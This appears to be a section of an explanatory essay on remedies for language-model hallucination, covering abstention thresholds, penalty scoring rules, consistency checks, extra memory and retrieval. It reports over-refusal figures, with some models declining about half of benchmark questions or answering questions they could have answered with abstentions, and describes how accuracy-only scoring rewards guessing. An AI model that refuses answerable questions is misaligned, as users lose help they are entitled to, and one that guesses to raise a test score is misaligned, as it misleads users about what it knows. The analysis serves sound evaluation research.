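A remedy can move a model along the trade-off between recall and false acceptance, or it can improve the trade-off by adding information about the facts. If a model uses its existing information badly, using it better can also reduce both missed facts and false acceptances.

Raising the threshold moves a model along the trade-off. It can't separate facts from non-facts with exactly the same score, but real scores are more spread out than in the theory, so a higher threshold usually removes some errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies a threshold to a separate confidence estimate. Changing that threshold lets the same model serve both cautious and less cautious applications. Training a model to abstain also reduces hallucination, but how often the model answers is then fixed.

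Comparisons between models can therefore be misleading unless they account for how often each one answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. This suggests Gemma could have abstained much more without losing correct answers, though the two models may differ in how well they detect their own errors.

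The drawback of a strict threshold is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. On the same benchmark, GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 Mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. These figures don't measure how many correct answers the models withheld. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents recognise when not to act, uses paired tasks to measure both excessive and insufficient abstention.

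*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines an instruction to abstain with an abstention layer. With both, three OpenAI models hallucinated on 0% to 4% of the questions in a 50-question test. Most of the reduction came from the instruction. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hallucinated on none of the questions with the instruction alone, and adding the layer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. The two GPT-4o models also abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

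### More weight on non-facts

Developers can also make errors on non-facts count more during training, as Guo and Li recommend. But with a fixed memory budget, this changes only the score that facts and accepted non-facts share. It can shift the trade-off only by making the model store more.

Their experiments suggest that, past a certain point, putting more weight on facts brings small improvements on facts and disproportionately large losses on non-facts.

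Applying this to language models is harder because developers would have to generate the non-facts themselves, and each example of a false birthday directly rules out only one date for one person.

### Scoring rules that penalise errors

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

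Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L, which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, answering is worthwhile only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively.

No single penalty suits every question. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a wrong birthday may be harmless in casual use but serious if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. They want developers to add such rubrics to established benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests have little influence on which models look best.

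Telling two models how their answers will be scored can change which one appears to know more. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined most questions. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

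In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If so, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The figures below follow from their published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a point:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of given answers that were correct |
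|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

The last column bears on the dispute about inevitability. Suppose a model with 4 bits per birthday picks at random from the true date and the 23 wrong ones it accepts. Two such answers agree 1 time in 24, so the check would cut wrong answers from 96% of questions to 4%. Answers that agreed would still be wrong 23 times out of 24, so the check would reduce errors only by making the model answer less often. In the actual experiment, the remaining answers were more accurate, so the models had useful information that a single answer didn't reveal. Lack of memory therefore can't explain all their errors, at least on these questions.

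All four models did worse with the check under the usual accuracy score, but better under a stated penalty of 1 point per error. They also did better under an open rubric with no penalty, but in that comparison the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Merely stating the 1-point penalty also helped. GPT-5's net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted too little to larger penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

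This experiment changed prompts, not training. It shows that models can respond to a stated penalty and that accuracy scores discourage a useful check, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination those scores have caused. *AgentAbstain* describes separate work proposing to train models with scoring rules that encourage abstention.

Scoring rules add no information about the facts, so they can't give a model a better trade-off than its memory allows. If a birthday model has a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, 73% of the dates it accepts are true. If each date is decided separately, the model should accept all of those dates when the penalty for an error is 1 point and none when it is 3. Log-loss already penalises confident errors heavily, and the optimal model under log-loss still gives some non-facts high confidence.

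### More memory for the facts

Storing more information about each fact lets a model accept fewer non-facts without rejecting more facts. At full recall, cutting the false-acceptance rate from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 6 more bits per fact, or 6 million bits for a million facts. That is 3 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or about 35 million at the 0.17 bits per parameter that Guo and Li measured in their larger fine-tuned adapters. Both are small compared with current models, but a larger model may use its extra capacity for other things.

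Fine-tuning directly on the facts is meant to prevent this. Guo and Li argue that it encourages the model to devote more of its memory to them, but they don't compare hallucination rates before and after fine-tuning. However, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination but later increased it.

Miao and Kearns found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The drop was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. They argue that the repetition is a way to deliberately increase miscalibration, because it makes the model overconfident in facts it has learned well. The inequality in the reduction allows fewer errors when δ, the miscalibration term, is larger.

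It is less clear that repetition improves the model's ability to reject false claims. Miao and Kearns measured the share of generated statements that were false, which can fall simply because the model generates the repeated facts more often. Measuring false acceptance at fixed recall, on a test that includes facts that weren't repeated, would show whether the trade-off between the two had shifted.

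### Retrieval and independent checks

With retrieval, a model searches an outside source before it answers. A database that stores each name and birthday in full lets the model reject every other date for those people, however little it remembers. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, both argue that retrieval shifts the trade-off in this way, but neither paper tests it.

Retrieval also creates new ways to fail. The search may return the record of someone with the same name, or the model may misread the right record. *AgentAbstain* cites evidence that models with retrieval refuse too often in ways that depend on their confidence in the retrieved text. Some questions also have no available answer, such as a person's birthday when no source gives it. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scores still reward guessing on these questions.

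A second checker with its own information can also shift the trade-off. If an independent checker lowers the false-acceptance rate from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024, wrong dates accepted per person fall from about 23 to about 0.36. The reduction could be much smaller if the checker learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes. Requiring both to agree also lowers recall. If each accepts 95% of the true birthdays and their misses are independent, together they accept about 90%.
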